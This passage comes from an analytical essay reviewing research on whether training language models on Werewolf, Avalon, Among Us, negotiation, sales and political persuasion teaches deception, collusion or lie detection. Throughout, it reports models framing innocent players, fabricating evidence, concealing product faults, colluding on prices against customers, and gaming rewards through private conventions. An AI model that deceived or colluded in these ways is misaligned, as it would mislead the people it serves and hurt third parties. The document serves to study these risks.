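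It is harder to say how much a Werewolf player's suspicion would help elsewhere. A third of the players in that game are werewolves, whereas most people in ordinary dealings aren't trying to cheat. Suppose a model flags 80% of liars and 20% of honest people. In Werewolf, two-thirds of the players it flags are werewolves. If it were equally suspicious in a market where 2% of sellers lie, fewer than 8% of the sellers it flagged would be liars.

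Wongkamjan and colleagues built a lie detector for Diplomacy that seldom flagged true messages, whereas a language model they tried for comparison flagged many. They suggest using such a detector to slow users down so they can question a suspicious offer before accepting it. A false alarm would then delay the user briefly and do little harm to an honest seller.

### Skills that also serve deception

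Training that makes a model good at detecting lies may also make it a good liar. The Decoder reported on a Werewolf benchmark by Foaster.ai in which GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games. Every pair of models played ten games in each role, so GPT-5 must have won more than 90% of its games both as a werewolf and as a villager. The benchmark prompted models to play rather than training them on the game, but it shows that one model can be very good at both roles.

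Dafoe and colleagues raise the dual-use problem themselves. An agent that cooperates by talking must learn to send messages that others take to be honest and to tell honest messages from deceptive ones, and both abilities are also useful for deception. Understanding what a partner needs can help an agent find a fair deal or a weakness. An agent that can commit to a course of action can make credible threats as well as credible promises.

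Smith and colleagues ran a contest in which participants wrote code to guide a language model, without retraining it, through unfamiliar social situations such as haggling, choosing a pub with friends and organising workers. Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm. Developers who want more cooperative agents would therefore have good reason to train persuasion and punishment, which are among the skills that critics worry about most.

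Dafoe and colleagues still expect large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides make them, just as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also suggest that communication may favour cooperation, since listeners can ignore messages that don't help them, and that large cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than small parasitic ones.

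The chess comparison is the least convincing of these when applied to game training, because it assumes that both sides train, and a sales agent's customers don't. Customers could use trained agents too, but then the outcome would depend on who can afford the better one. They also can't easily ignore the seller's messages if they want to buy something. The argument is stronger for agents that meet repeatedly, have similar abilities and can check what the others did.

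### Cooperation against outsiders

A model can also become a reliable partner and use that reliability to harm others. Two shops that sell the same product face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do well if they keep prices high, but either could do better for a while by undercutting the other. The repeated-game condition explains how the shops can keep prices high at their customers' expense.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would collude without being told to. They put two pricing agents in a simulated market. After each round, an agent saw both prices and the demand for its own product. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit, with no suggestion that it should collude, retaliate or avoid price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and they didn't know that their competitor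 was a computer. They quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When it repeated the instruction to focus on long-term profit, total profits came close to what a single monopolist would have earned. When it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

The agents' pricing resembled forgiving reciprocity. They answered a competitor's low price by lowering their own, and the response faded over several rounds. Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war helped keep prices up. They rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, taken from another run. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main result also holds for the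 newer GPT-5.2.

Agents can also collude by dividing up customers. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a simulation in which agents did this while choosing how much of several products their companies would sell.

The experiments show that models can already sustain the kind of reciprocity that advocates want to strengthen, and that this reciprocity can harm people outside the agreement. They don't show that game training causes collusion, because none of these agents had trained on pricing games, and Fish and colleagues don't know what in the models' earlier training made them avoid price wars.

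Werewolf rewards something similar. Suppose two werewolves and three villagers, one of them the Seer, are left after the night's killing. One werewolf claims to be the Seer and accuses the real one, and the other pretends to be convinced. They now need only one more vote for a majority. If they get it, the execution leaves two werewolves and two villagers, and the werewolves win. Their success depends on working well together to deceive the villagers.

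Whether training teaches a model helpful or harmful cooperation depends on whose losses count towards its score. Suppose two sellers charge high prices, which raises each one's profit from 1 point to 3 and leaves their customers 5 points worse off. A score that adds up only the sellers' profits rises by 4, so training favours collusion. If the score also includes the customers' losses, it falls by 1, and training favours competition.

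## What training on hidden-role games has changed

In hidden-role games, some players must deceive and others must catch them, so researchers can check whether training improves deception, detection, both or neither. A model can also win more often without improving at either, for example by making fewer invalid moves or by settling on a private signal with copies of itself.

### Rewarding wins alone

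Zhang and colleagues, most of them from Peking University and Alibaba, released one of the broadest of these studies as a preprint in October 2026. They used six games and openly available models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In their first experiment, a model played one player, whose role changed from game to game, while fixed models played everyone else. The model scored 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost.

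This reward often failed to produce steady gains. In Werewolf, the average score peaked at 0.88 during training but ended around 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the whole run. Scores in One Night Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf, ended about where they started, and scores in Spyfall stayed fairly flat. In Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, a game of clues about a hidden culprit, the score rose to 0.75 and fell back to 0.50. The best result came from Secret Hitler, in which players elect governments that may include members of a hidden team. The model finished at about 0.63 but averaged 0.61 over the run, so most of any improvement must have come early.

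He et al. got much steadier results from the same kind of reward. On the three games they used for training, imitation alone raised Qwen3-4B's win rate from 33% to 57%, and adding reward training raised it to 81%. Performance on these games also improved in eleven further runs, ten of which used a lighter version of the method.

Several differences could explain the contrast. He and colleagues first trained their model by imitation, so it could already produce valid moves when reward training started. They also tested it on a fixed set of 720 starting positions and let it control its whole team, so any improvement applied to every player on that team. Zhang and colleagues measured progress in the training games themselves, where a single trained player had to change the result for a group of untrained ones.

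To test whether a model trained on three hidden-role games had learned to play such games in general, He and colleagues kept three others out of training: Spyfall, Resistance (the game on which Avalon is based) and Chameleon, in which one player tries to hide that it doesn't know a secret word. Imitation barely changed the win rate on these games, from 39% to 40%, but reward training raised it to 54%.

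The 54% is favourable because it comes from the version of the model that did best on the unseen games. When the researchers repeated the run, the win rate on those games reached 51% early on and then fell to 38%, about the same as the untrained model. The ten lighter runs averaged 46%. With the main method, models of 1.7 and 32 billion parameters ended above 80% on the training games, but reward training added only 4 and 7 points on the unseen ones.

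Models can also learn to win without any social skill. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a simplified version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates do tasks around a small map while one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the players discuss it and vote to eject a suspect.

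When the researchers trained all the crewmates together, they sometimes learned to stay silent during the discussion and vote against the only player who spoke, the imposter. Tricks like this won nearly every game until the imposter adapted. The researchers got rid of them by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed, so that the others couldn't rely on a private convention.

### Reading other players

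Zhang and colleagues got clearer results when they directly rewarded a model for inferring players' hidden roles. They showed it part of a game and asked it to name each player's side in Avalon, or the werewolves in Werewolf. The software had the correct answers, so it could score each guess without waiting for the game to end. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon and from 0.46 to 0.65 in Werewolf.

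The first two columns below give scores on these reading tasks early and late in training. The other two give gains on the influence tasks described in the next part. The preprint reports these gains as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points.

| Model | Naming sides in Avalon | Naming werewolves | Votes for the Minion's target | Team votes going the intended way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
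| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.65 | +11.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.65 | +3.2 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.44 | +2.1 | +10.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +5.8 | +18.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | placeholder | 0.29 to 0.38 | +28.7 | +16.3 |

The table has a gap because the authors call their DeepSeek-7B curve for Avalon a "placeholder" until a stable run finishes. In earlier runs, the reward made the model better at spotting evil players but less accurate on good ones, so they switched to rewarding plain accuracy. But in a game with three good players and two evil ones, a model can still score 0.60 by calling everyone good.

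Qwen2.5-7B seems to have learned more than a good default guess. Before training, its accuracy in Avalon fell from 0.58 at the first mission to 0.41 at the third, even though later missions come with more votes and results to reason from. After training, it rose from 0.71 to 0.80. In Werewolf, its score fell from 0.42 on the first day to 0.34 on the third before training, and rose from 0.53 to 0.75 after training. If the model had only learned how many evil players to expect, we would not expect it to improve most late in the game, when there is the most evidence. The Werewolf gain also appeared in four separate training runs, ranging from 15 to 36 points.

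Getting better at reading other players can also help the deceptive side. In Avalon, an evil player called the Assassin gets a last chance to win by guessing who Merlin is. When Zhang and colleagues trained models in one fixed role at a time and rewarded only wins, the Assassin was the only one of four roles to improve clearly and steadily. The trained Assassin said very little during the missions, often just agreeing with others, and focused on the final guess. So a model trained only to win for the evil side mainly got better at detecting hidden roles. A reward for winning seems to work best when the result depends on one identifiable decision.

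Sarkar and colleagues also trained crewmates to listen. Between messages, the software asked every surviving crewmate whom it would vote for, and training raised the probability that the model gave to the real imposter. Crewmates trained this way and also rewarded for useful messages won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on game rewards. Most of the improvement came from the listening training. Without it, a model that had already learned to identify imposters quickly lost the ability and voted roughly at random.

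The model in He et al. learned to vote better when rewarded only for winning. When it played for the side that has to find the hidden players, the share of its votes that went to a hidden player rose from 63% after imitation training to 82% after reward training. In games it had not seen in training, the share rose from 47% to 64%. A reward for winning can therefore teach a model to detect hidden players, at least if the model already plays competently.

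### Changing other players' minds

Zhang and colleagues come closest to rewarding deception in a task based on the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolves do. The model chose another player to blame, and its reward depended on how many of the others voted for that player and how many avoided voting for the werewolf. The Minion therefore has to steer the others towards a conclusion it knows is wrong.

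Results varied much more than they did for social reading. The share of votes for the Minion's chosen target rose by about 29 points for DeepSeek-7B, 12 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 2 to 6 for the other three models. The werewolf team's win rate rose by 48 points with DeepSeek-7B as the Minion and by only 4 to 17 with the others. All four repeat runs of Qwen2.5-7B improved, by 7 to 26 points, and its messages grew longer in each.

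DeepSeek-7B improved the most at steering votes and the least at naming werewolves. This is only one model, but it shows that the two skills need not improve together. A Minion already knows who the werewolf is, so it can get better at misdirection without getting better at working out who is lying.

Influence improved more evenly when the task was simpler. Zhang and colleagues had the other players in Avalon vote on a proposed mission team before and after the model made a single statement for or against it. Training raised the share of group decisions that went the intended way for all five models, by 11 to 21 percentage points. Three of the four models with complete Avalon results gained more on this task than at naming players' sides in the same game.

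Comparing votes before and after a message shows whether players moved towards the speaker's goal, but not whether the speaker was honest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have succeeded through evidence, clarity, repetition, confidence or a quirk of the listening model.

Sarkar and colleagues rewarded changes in belief as well. Let $B$ be the sum of the probabilities that the surviving crewmates give to the real imposter. A crewmate's reward for speaking is the change in that sum:

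$$r = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose three crewmates start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the true imposter, which add up to 0.9. If another crewmate speaks and the probabilities become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the sum rises to 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.6. The researchers reversed the sign for the imposter, so an imposter that lowered the sum from 0.9 to 0.3 would also earn 0.6. This comes close to a direct reward for deception as defined earlier, because the imposter gains whenever the others become less likely to believe the truth.

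Trained imposters learned to copy the way crewmates talk and to accuse their accusers, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them. But the crewmates were also training, in alternating rounds, and they still won between 51% and 56% of games against imposters trained specifically to beat them, with no significant drop in their win rate. This fits the earlier argument that listeners who learn from experience become harder to fool. Both sides were small models exchanging messages of at most 20 tokens (roughly a short sentence), so the result may not hold for more sophisticated liars.

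The honest players, called crewmates, also often made up evidence, such as claiming to have seen a player leave a room, and chose whatever was most likely to convince the others. Their reward explains this, since an invented sighting of the real imposter raises the others' belief in the truth as much as a real sighting does and so earns the same score. The earlier example of the accused villager assumed that honest roles would reward honest persuasion, but this experiment shows that they can also reward lying. Sarkar and colleagues don't know whether their model had learned to invent evidence as a tactic or was too small to remember what it had seen. They consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and suggest that future work also train for truthfulness.

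### The deceptive side against a new opponent

He et al. provide the clearest comparison between the majority side, which has to find the hidden players, and the hidden side, which has to avoid being found. They tested their trained Qwen3-4B model on all six games, first against Gemma-3-27B, its opponent in training, and then against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played before. The table gives the percentage of games that Qwen3-4B won.

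| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against the training opponent | 26.1 | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| Majority, against the new opponent | 30.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 |
| Hidden, against the training opponent | 45.8 | 51.9 | 74.4 |
| Hidden, against the new opponent | 26.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Reward training helped the majority side by about the same amount against Gemma-3-27B, the opponent used in training, and against a new opponent. For the hidden side, it added 22 points against Gemma-3-27B and nothing against the new opponent. The model seems to have learned which deceptions work on Gemma-3-27B, as expected when it trains against a single opponent that never changes. Another possible explanation is that the new opponent is better at detecting deception in general, and results from only one new opponent can't show which explanation is right.

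Imitation, by contrast, raised the hidden side's win rate against the new opponent from 27% to 38%. The model had copied winning turns from three stronger models, so it may have picked up ways of hiding that work more widely. He and colleagues suggest that a model may need more varied opponents to learn deception that carries over to new ones. If so, a developer who varied the opponents to make training more robust could also make the model's deception work against more of them.

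Reward training also changed how the hidden players deceived. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labeled each speech without being told which stage of training it came from. The share of speeches that accused a player the speaker knew was innocent rose from 22% after imitation to 34%, then to 40% with further training. Over the same period, the share that stated a known falsehood about the game fell from 13% to 8%, then to 7%. The falsehood figures exclude Undercover, where the hidden players pretend to have been given the same word as everyone else. They did so in half of their speeches after reward training.

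Other players can check the record to catch a werewolf that invents a fact about last night's vote, but the record can't disprove a werewolf's claim that an innocent player is suspicious. In the earlier example, a fine for false statements pushed the accused werewolf towards evasion. There was no fine here, but the chance of being caught plausibly had a similar effect. Someone who counted only outright falsehoods would conclude that training had made this model more honest, even though it was framing innocent players more often.

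Between 180 and 240 training updates, the model's win rate on its training games rose from 81% to 86%, but it lost much of its skill at playing the hidden side in unfamiliar games. Its wins as the spies in Resistance fell from 52 of 60 games to 27, partly because the spies had stopped reliably sabotaging missions. As the Chameleon, it had usually been able to guess the secret word when caught. With further training, it sometimes produced nonsense instead, in one case saying that it needed to eat some cheese before guessing its own clue.

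### Learning to agree

The majority side's gains came largely from better coordination. In Werewolf, the Seer announced what it had learned in 63% of its speeches after reward training, compared with 35% before. The share of votes in which all the villagers chose the same player rose from 35% to 64%. In 37 of 60 games, every villager voted for the same werewolf on the first day, and the villagers won 36 of those games.

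This is partly cooperation, since a Seer who speaks up takes a risk to help the team, but some of the agreement was copying. In one game the Seer said that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted" and that this seemed suspicious. The other three villagers repeated the speech word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. They voted out a werewolf and won. At that stage of training, 43% of the model's speeches were near-copies of earlier ones. Copying works well when every teammate runs on the same weights and the first speaker is right. In Chameleon, the hidden player also copied, repeating a citizen's clue and accusation until the group voted out an innocent player.

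Zhang and colleagues took coordination further by training a whole side at once, with one model playing every role. The model earned rewards for identifying hidden roles, moving group decisions in a useful direction, and achieving intermediate successes such as voting out a werewolf. The researchers recorded wins but didn't reward them directly. In six-player Werewolf, the good side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%, and in the nine-player version it rose from about 10% to at least 95%. In Avalon, the trained side went from winning almost no games to winning 65% to 75% of them.

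These gains are the largest in the preprint, but they are hard to interpret. The reward for influence counts how often other players follow a speaker's lead, and most of the other players on the good side are copies of the same model. Training could raise that score by making the speaker more convincing or by making its copies more willing to follow. Sarkar and colleagues froze one crewmate to limit this problem, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained the whole side together.

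The trained villagers won between 72% and 96% of their games against nine unfamiliar models, playing 100 games of nine-player Werewolf against each. It is therefore unlikely that they had only learned one opponent's habits. The results don't show how well the trained model would play with teammates other than copies of itself, which a deployed model is more likely to have.

Zhang and colleagues also had evaluators rate complete games without knowing whether the good side was trained. They collected 89 ratings for each version on a scale from 1 to 5:

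- overall value rose from 1.43 to 2.52;
- social reading rose from 1.35 to 2.25;
- influence and coordination rose from 1.54 to 2.70;
- strategic correctness rose from 1.21 to 2.38;
- human-like play rose from 1.64 to 2.00, a change that was not statistically significant in matched games.

Evaluators rated the games with trained models higher, but the average was still below the middle of the scale. The preprint describes the evaluators as invited human participants, but it also describes a check that removed games in which an opponent came from the same family as the "evaluator model", so a language model may have supplied some of the ratings. The evaluators judged only the good side, so their scores don't measure whether training makes a model a better liar.

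### Playbooks instead of training

Methods that change only the prompt are a useful comparison with training because they show how much a model can improve from better advice alone. In one such method, SPARTAN (Self-Play and Reflect-Transfer), a model plays against itself, reads the transcripts and writes a strategy guide, which the researchers then add to its prompt.

An anonymous draft, *Social Gym and SPARTAN*, appeared to show that such guides help deceivers and hurt the honest side. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini its own guides for Werewolf, Spyfall and Resistance over four rounds of play and revision. On average, the deceptive side's win rate rose from 24% to 43% in the best round. When the honest side had the guide instead, its win rate fell from 76% to between 59% and 67%. But each condition had only 30 games, so the margin of error for a single result is about 18 points either way.

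*SocialGym*, the later version of the work by He and colleagues, doubled the number of games and found weaker evidence that reflection favours deception. With the first guide, the deceptive side's win rate rose from 34% to 45%, and the honest side's rose from 66% to 69%. The honest side dropped below its starting point only with later guides. Almost all of the deceptive side's gain came from Werewolf, where its win rate rose from 37% to 67%, while Spyfall and Resistance barely changed. The deceptive side's starting win rate also differed by 10 points between the two versions, about as much as the improvement itself. On this evidence, a guide can make a model much better at playing a werewolf, but reflection does not generally favour deception.

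A prompting experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests why advice on persuasion can backfire. They asked models playing the good side in Werewolf to write down their beliefs about the other players, to plan how to influence them, or to do both. Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games with neither instruction, 34% with both, and 12% when it only planned its influence. A villager who is good at rallying the group but hasn't worked out who the werewolves are can lead it to execute the wrong person.

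### Honesty outside the game

Only one of these training experiments, by He and colleagues, tested honesty outside the game. They used AI-LieDar, a set of simulated conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. Another model, GPT-6-Luna, played the customer and judged the replies. The table shows how Qwen3-4B behaved, as percentages of 290 conversations.

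| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| After imitation | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| After 180 reward updates | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| After 240 reward updates | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

A partial lie here means concealing the problem or being evasive about it. Reward training reduced outright falsehoods from 47% to 31% of conversations. When partial lies are included, deception went from 74% after imitation to 79% and then 76%. The model didn't become clearly more truthful under reward training, since the changes in truthful answers were too small to be statistically significant. It replaced statements that a customer could later prove false with omissions and vague answers, much as the hidden players had replaced checkable lies with accusations.

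The largest increase in truthful answers came from imitation, before the model had received any reward for winning. The games may not have caused this increase, because the model was imitating GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B and may have picked up their general manner of answering along with their tactics. Training another copy of the model on the same three models' writing about other subjects would help show whether the games mattered.

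The test also can't show which role caused the shift towards concealment, because the model trained on both sides. Hiding information helps a werewolf, but it also helps a citizen in Chameleon, who mustn't reveal the secret word. Researchers could train one copy only in the majority roles and another only in the hidden ones, then compare how honest each is with customers.

The models with the most direct incentive to mislead have been tested even less. Zhang and colleagues rewarded their Minions for sending votes to the wrong player, and Sarkar and colleagues rewarded their imposters for making others doubt the truth. Both teams measured the resulting behaviour only inside the games, and neither tested whether the models would mislead someone who asked them for help. None of the three teams had their trained models play against people, so it is unknown whether people would be easier or harder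 to fool than the other models in the games.

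## What training on negotiation, selling and persuasion has changed

Players cast as werewolves in the game Werewolf have to lie, so a model that lies in that role may only be following the rules. But the rules of a sales contest or a negotiation over hats don't require anyone to mislead, and an honest player can win. If a model becomes more deceptive after training on one of these contests, the most likely reason is that training rewarded deception. Another possibility is that the model learned to write more detailed messages and got more details wrong, since language models make things up even when they have nothing to gain. It therefore helps to know how much a trained model gained from its new habits, as well as how often it misled people.

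### Deceit that nobody asked for

The earliest example is Meta's negotiation system, which Park and colleagues cite as a case of unintended deception. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues built it from small recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind today's language models. Two players bargained over five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and neither scored anything if they failed to agree.

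The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One network then practised against a fixed copy of the imitator, with its own score as the reward. Before each turn, the most sophisticated version also drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one that led to the best average score.

In one negotiation with a person, this version valued the two hats at 5 points each and everything else at nothing. It first asked for the hats and all four books. When the person refused, it said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person accepted, and the system scored 10 points to the person's 6. By asking for books it didn't want, it had made giving them up look like a concession. This is deception as defined earlier, although the system never said anything false. The person made a false claim, saying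 the ball was worth nothing to them when it was worth 2 points.

Lewis and colleagues found many such cases, but they don't say how many, or whether the imitator did the same before reward training. The example also comes from the version that planned ahead, so the trick may come more from planning during play than from any change in the weights.

Reward training without planning raised the network's average score against the imitator from 5.4 to 7.1. Against people, the average fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because the share of negotiations that ended in a deal dropped from 77% to 67%. With planning added, only 57% ended in a deal. The trained networks tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked on the imitator, but people often preferred to score nothing rather than give in.

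In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a broader test with more recent language models. They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates for Congress, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The simpler of the two training methods taught the model to imitate the version most characters chose. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what each character thought of the two versions. El and Zou prompted the models to stay true to the source material.

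El and Zou measured the gain by having the characters choose between messages from the trained and untrained models, using new products, candidates and stories. They checked for deception by asking GPT-4o whether a sales pitch involved conduct that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, and whether a campaign statement or post contained any number that wasn't in the source. The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that had gained nothing would be chosen 50% of the time.

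| Contest | Model | Choices won against untrained version | Flagged messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Invention increased most clearly in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with invented numbers nearly tripled. That share reached the same level when El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. But Llama's posts became more popular while containing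 fewer invented numbers.

The sales result is weaker than it looks. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise comes from Llama trained with text feedback, and is an increase from about 23 flagged pitches out of 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o judged each set of pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged the same share before and after training. The second audience provides better evidence, because Llama's flagged pitches rose from 2.4% to 3.6% and the share in every round after training was higher than in any round before it. In the elections, by contrast, the average increase in invented numbers disappeared with the second audience.

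Success and deception also don't rise together as closely as the idea of a bargain implies. When Qwen trained on sales with the simpler method, it won only 50.1% of choices, yet the share of its pitches flagged as deceptive rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The added deception can't have won it many customers. Some of the increase may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from competition. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches instead of winning ones would help to separate the two effects.

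Even so, the contest did little to reward accuracy. The simulated customers chose between two pitches and couldn't inspect the watch case, return it or leave a bad review, so an invented feature could win a sale without being penalised. El and Zou point out that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. But the 38 people in their own test also had only the two descriptions, and they chose the trained Llama model's version 56% of the time.

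### When misleading the listener costs points

Developers can change the reward so that deception loses points. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, after measuring how much ordinary models mislead a listener in four kinds of conversation. A seller tried to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two players divided items as in *Deal or No Deal?*. Even when not told to deceive, the models misled their listeners in about a quarter of their turns, according to a judge model.

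The table uses the researchers' preferred measure, belief misalignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs from the truth. The table compares two Llama models before ("base") and after ("instruction-tuned") Meta trained them to follow instructions.

| Conversation | Llama 8B, base | Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | Llama 70B, base | Llama 70B, instruction-tuned |
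|---|---|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity appeal | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Dividing items | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Instruction tuning made both models less misleading about nutrition and charity, but more misleading about the house. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the base models may not have engaged with the strategic side of selling well enough to benefit from deception. They also write that instruction-tuned models often became more deceptive when dividing items, but for these two models the score fell or stayed the same. A developer who checked only the nutrition conversation would have concluded that instruction tuning had made the models more honest overall.

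The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the 8-billion-parameter base model on the house conversation, with a reward based on the whole exchange instead of single replies. In the most successful run, the reward was higher the less the model misled the buyer. It depended on what the buyer came to believe, so a misleading hint could lower it as much as a lie. In the earlier werewolf training, an accused werewolf could avoid the penalty for false statements by changing the subject.

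| Model | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to succeed at the task | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Imitated a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained to mislead less (best run) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that their best run reduced deception by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. The reduction is about 74% compared with the base model, which is the one they trained. Task success fell by about a quarter. They describe this as no significant sacrifice, but it might matter to a company that sells houses.

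The other runs suggest that honesty did not cause that drop in task score. The model that the researchers trained only to succeed ended with the same score, 0.40, so something about the reinforcement learning itself may have hurt performance. The model that imitated a filtered set of conversations misled the buyer much less than the base model did and performed no worse on the task. MACHIAVELLI agents likewise kept most of their gains when researchers penalised harmful actions.

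In the run that rewarded success alone, belief misalignment barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.44. But the model got worse at persuading the buyer, so the run provides little evidence about whether this kind of training teaches deception when it works.

Asking a model to be honest was less reliable than penalising it. An instruction to be truthful lowered the belief misalignment of Google's Gemma-2-27B on the house task from 0.48 to 0.33, but raised the larger Llama model's from 0.67 to 0.75. El and Zou's models also misrepresented products despite an instruction to stay true to the description.

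The main weakness of the training result is that the researchers used the same measure for the reward and the test. Another language model supplied the buyer's beliefs, and the buyer trusted almost everything the seller said. The seller may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned which phrasings that buyer interprets correctly. Testing the trained seller with human buyers or on the charity appeal would help to settle this.

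### What people notice

People walked away from the stubborn negotiator, so a human audience can punish tactics that a simulated one tolerates. The best evidence on whether people also punish falsehoods comes from two large studies of political persuasion, though neither trained models on games. The first mostly tested ways of choosing what a model says, and the second only prompted models to persuade.

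Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 UK adults talk to language models about politics. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

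With two open Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It made the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, roughly as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average. Like an outcome reward, the selection favoured whatever seemed likely to persuade, but it didn't change the persuading model's weights.

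The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This did change the weights, and it had the opposite effect. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points, while persuasion barely changed. El and Zou's simpler method also trained models to imitate successful messages, but it usually made them less accurate. One difference is that El and Zou's models copied their own winning messages, whereas the Llama models copied conversations from a range of systems, including GPT-4o. Imitation can pass on the good or bad habits of whoever produced the examples, which may be why He and colleagues' Werewolf model became more truthful after imitation training.

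Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, true or false. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and selection made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 6, and about 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. The falsehoods didn't seem to be what made these models persuasive. When the largest Llama model was told to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and it became no more convincing.

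This mechanism differs from the werewolf example, where reward favours lying because telling the truth loses the game. A persuader gains by saying more, and its claims become less accurate because the reward doesn't depend on accuracy. Developers should therefore be able to penalise false claims without making the model much less persuasive. That fits the filtered-imitation result, in which a model misled the buyer less and still succeeded as often.

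The second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared prompted models with skilled human persuaders. The models shifted political opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions. They also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers. The models' advantage over debaters seems to come from writing more. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the debaters.

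Before the rematch, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them, seeing which of their conversations had worked, and reading what the AI would have said in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance.

Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was misinforming them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a reward based on what people say straight after a conversation wouldn't reflect that drop,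 so training on it wouldn't encourage a model to say things that hold up over time.

### An opponent who checks

Listeners who can't check a claim themselves may judge it better if someone else has a reason to check it. Debate, a method of supervising AI, is based on this idea. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between the answers. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

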